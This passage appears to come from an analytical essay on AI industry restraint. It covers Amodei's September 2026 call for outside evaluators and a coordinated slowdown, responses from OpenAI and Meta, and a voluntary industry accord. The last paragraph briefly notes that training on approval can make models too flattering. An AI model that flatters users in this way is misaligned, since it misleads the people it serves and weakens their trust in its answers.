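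Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for restraint across the AI industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among them, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (September 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

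Both companies thus promised the part that would lose them little ground to rivals, and neither promised to slow down alone. Firms in the middle row of the shop table, which hold back only if others do, would act this way, but so would firms in the top row that wanted to look responsible. The evaluators could help to distinguish the two kinds of firm. A company that is willing to slow down if its rivals do needs some way of knowing whether they have, and an outsider with access to the rivals' training could provide it.

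Other companies may not join a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026). Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026), so a company that breaks it mainly risks its reputation.

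None of Amodei's three steps limits how hard a company may train on approval or usage. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block releases over a model's behavior comes closer, but OpenAI made it alone and decides for itself whether a new version is too flattering.
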